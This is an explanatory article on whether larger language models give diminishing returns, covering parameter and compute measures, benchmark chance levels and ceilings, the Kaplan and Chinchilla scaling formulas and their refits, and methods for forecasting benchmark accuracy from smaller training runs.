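# Diminishing returns from larger language models on reasoning, social and cultural benchmarks

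## What counts as scale and what counts as a diminishing return

A large language model is a program that writes answers, essays and computer code by repeatedly computing how probable each possible continuation of a text is and picking one. From 2020 onward, the companies that build these models improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, at steeply rising cost. People have long argued about whether each further increase still brings a worthwhile gain. Much of the argument comes from confusion about terms, because people use "scale" for at least three quantities and "diminishing returns" for at least four complaints.

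### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values adjusted during training. "8B" means 8 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 family of open models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), includes 8B, 70B and 405B models.

Language models process text as tokens, which are a little shorter than a word on average. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated it at about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards. By this estimate, training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same figure Meta reports.

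Two models can rank in one order by parameters and in the opposite order by training compute. OpenAI trained the 175B GPT-3 (2020) on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Meta trained the 8B Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calculates as some 1,875 per parameter. The rule of six (six FLOPs per parameter per training token) gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for GPT-3 and about 7.2 × 10²³ for the 8B model. The Llama model therefore took more than twice the compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Developers accept the extra training cost because a smaller model is cheaper to run for users.

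Many recent models have two parameter counts, total and active. A dense model, such as any of the Llama 3 family, uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3, an open model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them per token, according to its model card. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Kimi K3 has seven times as many total parameters as the largest Llama 3 model, but about a quarter as many active ones.

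Training also has stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues text competently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything after that. It uses worked examples, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which in mathematics and coding can reward a model whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct. A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which can improve accuracy substantially. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a 6B model scored 20.6% on school mathematics problems when trained to show its working, but 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

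A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the term doesn't imply a particular size. Most frontier models are closed, meaning the developer sells access but keeps the parameter values private, and usually the parameter count as well.

### Benchmarks, chance levels and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and accuracy is the percentage that a model gets right. The older commonsense benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that people find easy. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) pairs the start of a scene with four possible endings. In one item, a woman is chasing a dog to give it a bath, and in the right ending the dog gets wet and runs off again. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that fooled another model but seemed absurd to people.

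Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the task is to choose which of them has less time before school. Changing "less" to "more" reverses the answer. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) found in *WinoGrande* that people get 94% of these items right. The Social IQa test, introduced by Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) in *SocialIQA*, covers motives, feelings and likely next actions. In one question, Alex has spilled a freshly cooked meal on the floor, and the options for what Alex will want to do next are to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess.

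Knowledge tests are harder for people. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. In one law question, a salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign and drives over explosives buried in the driveway. The options differ on whether he can recover damages, and on why.

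Multi-step reasoning tests require a chain of inferences. Each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from Cobbe and colleagues, takes two to eight steps. For example, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the model must work out how many each person eats (six). GPQA is a science test that domain experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, even though they spent an average of more than half an hour online per question. Many developers report scores only on GPQA's hardest 198 questions, the "Diamond" subset.

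| Benchmark | Answer format | Chance level | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 options | 25% | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | 2 options | 50% | 94% |
| Social IQa | 3 options | 33.3% | 84–87% |
| MMLU | 4 options | 25% | 34.5% (non-specialists), 89.8% (estimate for experts) |
| GSM8K | free answer | near 0% | none reported |
| GPQA | 4 options | 25% | 34% (non-experts), 65% (experts) |

A benchmark's chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, and the same score means different things when chance levels differ. An accuracy of 80% is 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score on WinoGrande, where chance is 50%, and 73% of the way on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

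Real improvement can be hard to detect when models score near chance. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on MMLU. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give, while the 175-billion-parameter model scored 43.9%. Anyone who saw only the three smaller models' results would have concluded that size makes no difference on this test, although on HellaSwag the small models were already well above chance and improved more smoothly with size.

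A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score it can register, and errors in the answer key push it below 100%. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the problems in GSM8K are broken. In one sample problem they print, six people drink 22 of Tina's 36 cans of soda, but the solution adds a stray 3 and leaves 11 cans instead of 14, so a correct solver would lose the mark. The 405B Llama 3 model scored 96.8% in 2024, so an error rate near 2% could account for most of the remaining 3.2 points. Scores that flatten this close to the ceiling are therefore weak evidence about the model.

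### Four meanings of "diminishing returns"

In November 2024, after press reports that new models at three leading companies had disappointed their makers, the economist Scott Sumner compared training to reading in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much. In the comments, the writer Gwern, who follows scaling research, addressed a different question, whether the field had expected returns to diminish. Gwern wrote that everyone in the field already knew this, that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had built the rate of decline into their forecasts.

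Sumner's complaint is about the yield of each added unit, whether a book or a parameter, and in this sense returns nearly always diminish. Suppose a model's score rises from 60% to 70% as it grows from 1B to 10B parameters, and from 70% to 80% as it grows from 10B to 100B. The first ten points took 9 billion added parameters and the next ten took 90 billion, so the yield per parameter fell by nine tenths. Loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct next token, follows a similar pattern. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters lowers loss by about 5%, and each doubling takes twice as many new parameters as the one before. The claim that very large models use their parameters inefficiently requires only diminishing returns in this sense, and hardly anybody disputes it.

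Measured per tenfold increase, the same imaginary model shows no diminishing returns, since it gains ten points each time. Many charts of AI progress implicitly use this measure because their horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) illustrates this with OpenAI's chart for o1, an early reasoning model. Accuracy on a mathematics contest rises in a straight line, but each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again.

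To show that the step beyond 70B parameters improves performance less than the step from 8B to 70B, one has to compare the gain per tenfold increase, because the steps differ in size. In Llama 3, the step from 8B to 70B is nearly ninefold and the next is less than sixfold. The same measure suits claims about social and cultural understanding, where the issue is whether a gap between two groups of people or questions narrows as models grow. Either kind of claim must also specify what grows tenfold, because Kaplan and colleagues found that gains tail off when parameters grow but training data do not.

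"Diminishing returns" can mean results worse than a scaling law predicted. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-line note on Gwern's site, defines the phrase this way. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or accuracy to parameters, data or compute. The formula already includes the expected decline in gains, so that decline doesn't count as a diminishing return in this sense. Any claim that forecasts from smaller models have failed must use this meaning. It is the most demanding of the four, because it requires a formula fixed in advance and a known increase in scale. By Forethought's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times the compute of the model before. Gwern argued that subtle gains would be unsurprising if a successor had only ten times as much.

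The same comment distinguishes several ways a large model might disappoint. It might predict text less well than the formula implied. It might predict text as well as expected without scoring higher on tests such as GPQA. Or its scores might rise without impressing users.

Users' indifference reflects practical value for money, which accuracy can overstate or understate. Forethought sharply criticizes the accuracy gained per unit of compute, but accepts that financial returns could rise so fast with quality that each larger model is a better investment than the last. For example, a system that is right 99% of the time might not need a human checker, while one that is right 95% of the time does. The last four points could then be worth more than all the earlier ones. Judging whether larger models are worth building therefore requires information about prices and uses as well as test scores.

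### The same scores on different measures

The unit of gain matters as much as the unit of scale. For example, three models, each ten times the size of the one before, might score 80%, 90% and 95%. The log-odds in the table are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so 80% becomes ln(80/20), or 1.39.

| Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
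| 80% | | 20% | 1.39 | |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 5 | 5% | 2.94 | 0.75 |

Suppose a test score rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95% over two steps in scale. The gain in points halves, but each step removes half of the remaining errors, and the log-odds rise by nearly the same amount each time. If errors in the answer key capped the score at 97%, avoidable mistakes would fall from 17% to 7% to 2%, and the second step would remove the larger share. None of these measures is correct in general. Someone who pays for every mistake will care about the error rate, while someone who wants to know how many more questions are answered correctly will care about points. Reporting only one measure therefore partly determines whether returns appear to diminish.

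### What else changes between a small open model and a frontier model

Real scores can follow the same pattern. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of WinoGrande, lists 69.2% for Llama 2 7B, 80.2% for Llama 2 70B and 87.5% for GPT-4. The gain shrinks from 11 points to about 7, while the error rate falls by 36% and then by 37%. Only the first step supports reading these scores as a curve of accuracy against size, because between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 the developer also changes, and with it the training data, the post-training and the release date. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can calculate the gain per parameter or per tenfold increase in size.

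The main difficulty in comparing an open 8B model with a closed frontier one is that they differ in more than size, and the other differences are not small. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-3 models and estimated that scoring 80% on GSM8K would take 10¹⁶ parameters. Three years later the 8B Llama 3 model scored 84.5% with about a millionth of that number. The estimate, which they called naive, assumed that data and methods would stay the same, but both changed. The same researchers had already found that training a second model to pick the best of 100 attempted solutions helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that UnifiedQA, an 11B model with extra training on other question sets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for the 175B GPT-3.

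Comparing models within one family removes much of this, but not all. Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models during post-training, which probably narrowed the gap between the 8B and 405B models' scores. In a separate experiment, Meta added the GSM8K training problems to the last phase of pretraining. The 8B model's score on held-out problems rose by 24%, while the 405B model barely improved. The apparent benefit of size therefore depends partly on the small model's training data.

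## What the scaling formulas predict for larger models

To separate the effects of model size and training data, researchers train many small models, varying the two independently, and fit a formula to the resulting losses. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30.

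### From the 2020 power law to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when text was plentiful, loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Because the formula is a power law, multiplying the parameters by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, whatever the starting size. Taken literally, the formula implies that loss can fall to zero, which cannot happen because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in the range they tested.

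Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the flattening into the formula. Their team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after the 70B model that the team trained to test its conclusions.

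E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. It reflects uncertainty in language itself; for example, no model can reliably predict whether a stranger's letter will begin "Dear Anna" or "Dear Ahmed". A loss of 1.69 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the correct token. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from its limited training text.

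### The calculation for 8B, 70B and 405B

The Llama 3 sizes are a convenient example, with 15 trillion training tokens for each model. For the 8B model, N^0.34 is about 2,330, so 406.4/N^0.34 is about 0.17.

| Parameters | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.949 |
| 70B | 0.083 | 0.084 | 1.857 |
| 405B | 0.046 | 0.084 | 1.820 |

Loss falls by 0.091 from 8B to 70B parameters and by 0.038 from 70B to 405B. The second increase in size is proportionally smaller, but that explains only part of the difference. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters still roughly halves, from about 0.097 to about 0.049.

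The formula predicts diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes about 54% of the remaining parameter term, because 10^−0.34 is 0.46, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 405B to 4 trillion parameters would lower it by another 0.025. A 405B model would fall short of the formula only if it improved on the 70B model in its family by clearly less than 0.038.

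Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that if one developer increases its training compute faster than another indefinitely, the gap between their losses peaks and then shrinks towards zero, because both losses approach the same floor. But halving the avoidable loss always takes the same multiple of compute, roughly 90-fold with the Chinchilla constants, so anyone who values each halving equally will see the leader pull further ahead.

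### What later refits changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the DeepMind training runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The original fitting software had stopped before finding the best fit, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit worse. In the worked example, the parameter terms barely change (0.17, 0.08 and 0.04), so the gains from adding parameters still shrink. The data term falls sharply, from 0.084 to 0.032.

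The formula is also robust to some errors in its inputs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts listed for DeepMind's models differed by up to 15.2% from a standard calculation based on the models' architecture. Refitting the formula with the alternative counts did not meaningfully change its constants.

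Extrapolation is much less reliable. A 405B model is 25 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula, and 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the most text any of those models was trained on. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including Llama 3's, and searched for alternative curves that fit the data at least as well as the standard method's curve. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

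Some of that spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. Researchers also haven't agreed on how far to extrapolate. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that only 13 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Every curve of the Chinchilla form predicts shrinking absolute gains, whatever its exact constants. But the third decimal place of a predicted loss at 405 billion parameters depends on those constants and deserves little trust.

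### When only one factor grows

The data term is the same in every row of the table because the amount of text never changes. With the original constants, it equals the parameter term at about 70B parameters and is nearly twice as large at 405B. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would have a loss only 0.046 lower than the 405B model's. Ten times the text would lower the 405B model's loss by 0.040, compared with 0.025 for ten times the parameters. With the refitted constants, the parameter term stays larger than the data term until about 1 trillion parameters. Data eventually becomes the bottleneck under both sets of constants, but today's largest models have reached that point only under the original set.

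Developers ran into this bottleneck around 2021. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion tokens. The original formula gives avoidable losses of 0.303 for Gopher and 0.301 for MT-NLG, so nearly doubling the size made almost no difference. The formula gives 0.247 for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

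| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4 trillion | 80.8% | 74.9% |
| Gopher | 280B | 300 billion | 79.2% | 70.1% |
| MT-NLG | 530B | 270 billion | 80.2% | 73.0% |

The smallest model has the best scores on both commonsense tests because the larger models were trained on too little text. A plot of these results against parameters alone could therefore give the false impression that size had stopped helping. The results agree only loosely with the formula, since the three models also differ in their training text and MT-NLG beats Gopher by more than a 0.002 difference in loss would suggest.

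### Compute-optimal training, and why developers go past it

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must train on less text. Compute-optimal training uses the split between model size and text that gives the lowest loss for the budget. Kaplan and colleagues advised that when the budget grows tenfold, parameters should grow 5.5 times and tokens 1.8 times. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by a little over three times each, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla, at a quarter of the size, scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%.

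The disagreement came largely from small models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), then corrected its flaws one at a time, using over 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. On one dataset, it fell from 0.84 to 0.71 when they counted the computation in the model's last layer, then to 0.60 when they shortened the warmup, an opening phase of training that had been too long for small models. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, in line with DeepMind's estimate.

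*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a compatible answer by simulation. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, out of their parameter counts. These are a negligible share of a large model but can be half of a tiny one. When Pearce and Song left them out of the Chinchilla formula for small models, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Errors that mattered only at small scale thus distorted plans for models hundreds of times larger, including GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

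Compute-optimal training doesn't account for the compute a model uses after release. Each input or output token takes about two operations per parameter, so a popular model can use more compute serving users than it did in training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13B model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. Training a 7B model for longer, until it matches the 13B one, saves 17% of the total compute.

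Meta trained the 8B Llama 3 model on more than 90 times the 160 billion tokens that a ratio of twenty tokens per parameter would give. To see whether such long training still helps, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling throughout, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs would predict. Only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained on the full 10,000 tokens per parameter.

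Repeated sampling is another reason to train small models for longer. Ten answers from a 7B model take about as much compute as one from a 70B model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked which model is most likely to produce at least one right answer on a fixed compute budget. They fitted their formulas to 106 models, all under 1 billion parameters, on eight tasks. The best choice was a much smaller model trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models, which did outperform the compute-optimal ones. Repeated sampling only brings this benefit when there is a way to pick out the right answer, such as automatic tests for computer code.

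These training choices affect how large the returns to size look. With the refitted constants, the predicted losses of an 8B and a 405B model differ by 0.26 if each gets 20 tokens per parameter. If both get 15 trillion tokens, the difference falls to 0.13, because the small model trains on far more data for its size. The real reduction is probably smaller, because Sardana and colleagues found slower progress at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. Still, a narrow gap between an 8B model and the largest model in its family partly reflects the longer training that developers now give small models.

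### Storing facts and carrying out procedures

The Chinchilla formula describes average loss over all kinds of text. Predicting the next token sometimes requires a stored fact, such as someone's birthplace, and sometimes a procedure, such as carrying a digit in a sum. There is some evidence that the two respond differently to added parameters.

The clearest measurements are of how much factual information models store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for up to 20 million people, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. Because they generated the attributes at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to reproduce them. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*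 (2026), which uses factual recall to estimate the size of closed models, reports a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter across later work.

Storage therefore grows in proportion to parameters, with no diminishing returns. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8B model could hold 16 billion bits and a 405B model 810 billion. Benchmark scores can rise much less than storage does. Allen-Zhu and Li point to a 70B Llama model that scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge, where the 7B version scored 48.9%. The larger model's score is only 1.3 times as high, but this does not show that it can store only 1.3 times as much. The gain is probably modest because the small model already holds the most common facts, and each additional fact is rarer and so answers fewer questions.

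How much knowledge a model stores also depends on its training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts useless text with one part biographies, the useful knowledge their models stored at 100 exposures per fact fell by a factor of about 20. When they marked the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address marks a text's source, it fell only by a factor of two.

The best evidence on procedures comes from *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which directly compares knowledge with computer code, used as a stand-in for reasoning. The researchers trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. At each budget, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to knowledge questions, and separately on code, using 19 datasets in all. The best size was larger for knowledge than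 for general text, and smaller for code, where more of the budget went to training data.

The difference might have arisen because the training text contained far more factual material (58%) than code (20%). To test this, the researchers varied both shares at the smallest budget, from 22% to 85% for factual material and from 11% to over 80% for code. A larger share of either kind raised the best model size for that skill, but at equal shares the best size was still larger for knowledge than for code. This is good evidence that the two skills differ, though writing code also requires remembering the names and conventions of a programming language, and reasoning in ordinary prose may behave differently. The result also concerns how to divide a budget, and does not show that larger models stop improving at code.

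Mixture-of-experts models offer another test because they add parameters without adding much computation per token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet a dense model with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning. A plausible explanation is that extra experts provide more room for facts, but each token still passes through the same number of processing steps. If so, the total parameter count of a model like Kimi K3 is a better guide to how much it can remember, and the active parameter count is a better guide to how well it can work through a problem in a single pass.

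Depth, the number of layers that a token passes through in sequence, might matter for the same reason, but average loss is a poor way to detect its effect. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model, after allowing for a small difference in size. If the shallower model were worse only on the few tokens that require a long chain of inference, that average would hardly change. The training method matters too, since Cobbe and colleagues improved a 6B model's results by training it to show its working.

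### Why power laws appear, and what they leave open

Researchers don't agree on why loss follows power laws. The most common explanation is that the frequencies of words and facts in the training data also follow a power law, with a few very common and a great many rare. If models learn the common ones first, each increase in scale picks up rarer material that contributes less to average loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, support a version of this explanation. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. They used only these two statistics to predict how loss falls with more data, and the predictions closely matched the results from models they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia text.

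Other researchers think the exponents depend less on the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions whether power laws in loss must come from power laws in the text. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general features of training fix the exponents, and derives a value of 1/3 from the function that models use to turn scores into probabilities. On this view, better data or a better architecture lowers coefficients such as A and B but does not change the exponents. Such improvements could make every model better without changing the fraction of avoidable loss that each tenfold increase removes. If the exponents come from the data, a different mix of text might also change that fraction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, because different settings produce different slopes.

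None of these theories predicts accuracy on a specific benchmark. Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher on every text collection DeepMind compared, yet it scored lower on 4 of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic (33% against 36%). Those scores are close enough to the 25% chance level that luck may explain them, but the loss formula can't be used to check. Smaller reductions in loss also don't necessarily mean smaller gains in accuracy. In Sardana and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on a large set of tasks tracked loss closely, and the same reduction in loss raised accuracy more when loss was already low.

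## How well benchmark accuracy can be forecast from smaller models

The Chinchilla formula predicts loss, so forecasting benchmark accuracy requires a second formula that converts loss into a score. Developers fit both formulas to small training runs before they start a large one. The accuracy of past forecasts matters for claims of diminishing returns, because nobody can show that a large model fell short of expectations without knowing how far off such forecasts usually are.

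### Fitting loss first, then accuracy

The standard method has two stages: fit loss to training compute, then fit accuracy to loss. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write it as

L = α · C^−β + γ

accuracy = a · σ(b · (L − l₀)) + c

C is training compute, and L is usually the loss on the benchmark's correct answers rather than on general text. The function σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score at very high loss is c, normally the chance level, and the ceiling is a + c. Accuracy is halfway between c and a + c when the loss equals l₀, and b, which is negative, sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls.

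In an invented example of the second stage, a four-option test has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, l₀ = 0.9 and b = −8, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2.

| Relative compute | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 31% | |
| 10 | 1.0 | 48% | 17 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 77% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 94% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 99% | 5 |

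Returns appear to accelerate on the lower half of the curve and diminish on the upper half, although the loss improves at a constant rate throughout. This method therefore predicts that gains in accuracy points will shrink near the top of a benchmark. Sardana and colleagues found that a given reduction in loss raised accuracy more once loss was low, which fits the lower half of the curve.

### Meta's forecast for its 405B model

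In 2024 Meta used the two-stage method to forecast how its 405B Llama 3 model would score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. It first trained small models on compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and identified the best model size for each budget. It then fitted a straight line to these models' loss on correct ARC-Challenge answers against training compute. Meta extended the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 3,800 times the compute of the largest of these runs, to predict the 405B model's loss.

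Meta then fitted a sigmoid from loss to accuracy. The fit also included its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small runs and so supplied points higher up the curve. The forecast was the accuracy on the sigmoid at the predicted loss. Meta published it as a curve on a chart and described it as a slight underestimate. The finished base model scored 96.1%, with a margin of error of 1.1 points.

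The forecast was accurate, but this benchmark was easy to forecast. At 96%, a sigmoid that runs from 25% to 100% is about five times flatter than at its midpoint, so an error in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy only about a fifth as much. The 70B model in the same family scored 92.9%, which left the 405B model little room to improve. Only the loss had to be extrapolated the full distance, because the Llama 2 models covered much of the second stage, which converts loss to accuracy. The same method could miss by much more on a test where the large model scores near the middle of the curve.

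### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the middle step for this reason. Their team at Apple carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

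−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute divides −ln Q by the same number. If that number is 2, a model that starts at 60% goes on to 77%, 88% and 94%. The gains in points shrink at every step, while the law itself never changes.

To test the law, the researchers fitted it to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was 1.2 points on WinoGrande, 3.0 on HellaSwag and 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. A more flexible formula, which allows one bend in the curve, fitted the small runs more closely than the direct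 law but forecast the large ones slightly worse.

A 6.7-fold increase in compute is only slightly larger than the step from 70B to 405B parameters on the same text. The step from 8B to 405B is about fifty-fold, and the Apple experiments did not test forecasts over a range that large. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those runs disturbed the fit. When they trained models on C4, a dataset of ordinary web text, scores in mathematics and coding stayed at chance, so a fitted law holds only for the data used to train the models.

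An average forecast error of 2 points is as large as many of the gains in dispute. By Meta's figures, its 70B and 405B base models scored less than 2 points apart on each of five commonsense tests. A forecast with errors averaging 2 points can't show whether such a gain was smaller than expected.

### Pooling models from many developers

Most researchers can't afford 130 training runs, and a typical family of open models comes in three to five sizes, too few to fit a curve with several constants. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided both problems by pooling 77 already released base models from 21 families.

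A single curve of accuracy against compute doesn't fit every model family, because some developers get far more out of the same compute than others. The researchers assumed that every model has a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into them. They collected scores on standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K, and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%.

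An observational scaling law then has two parts:

S = θ · log C + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = β · S + α

S is a model's capability, simplified here to a single number. Within a family, S rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all of them. The straight line for S fitted well within families, with compute explaining over 90% of the variation in the main capability.

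Pooling adds many more points to the curve relating S to performance on the new task. Because S comes from test scores, not compute, the curve can also include closed models such as GPT-4. Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks over many steps. They also used only models weaker than Llama 2 7B to predict the gains that larger models would get from writing out their reasoning.

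An observational law forecasts one benchmark from other benchmarks rather than from scale, so predicting the effect of ten times the compute still requires an estimate of how far S will rise. That estimate still relies on the few model sizes in the family concerned. Pooling also hides differences in training data that go beyond efficiency. A developer who adds a lot of mathematics to the training text can raise GSM8K scores without raising HellaSwag scores, and a model trained on the test questions will appear more capable than it is.

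### How often the fits hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier set of training runs to see how often accuracy followed a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. It did so closely for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

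The same researchers found that seemingly harmless choices in an experiment's setup could change a trend. Models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same HellaSwag curve when loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 seemed clearly the better training set when loss was measured on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell irregularly in one research group's experiments but followed a regular trend in another's. The two groups used different model architectures and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices.

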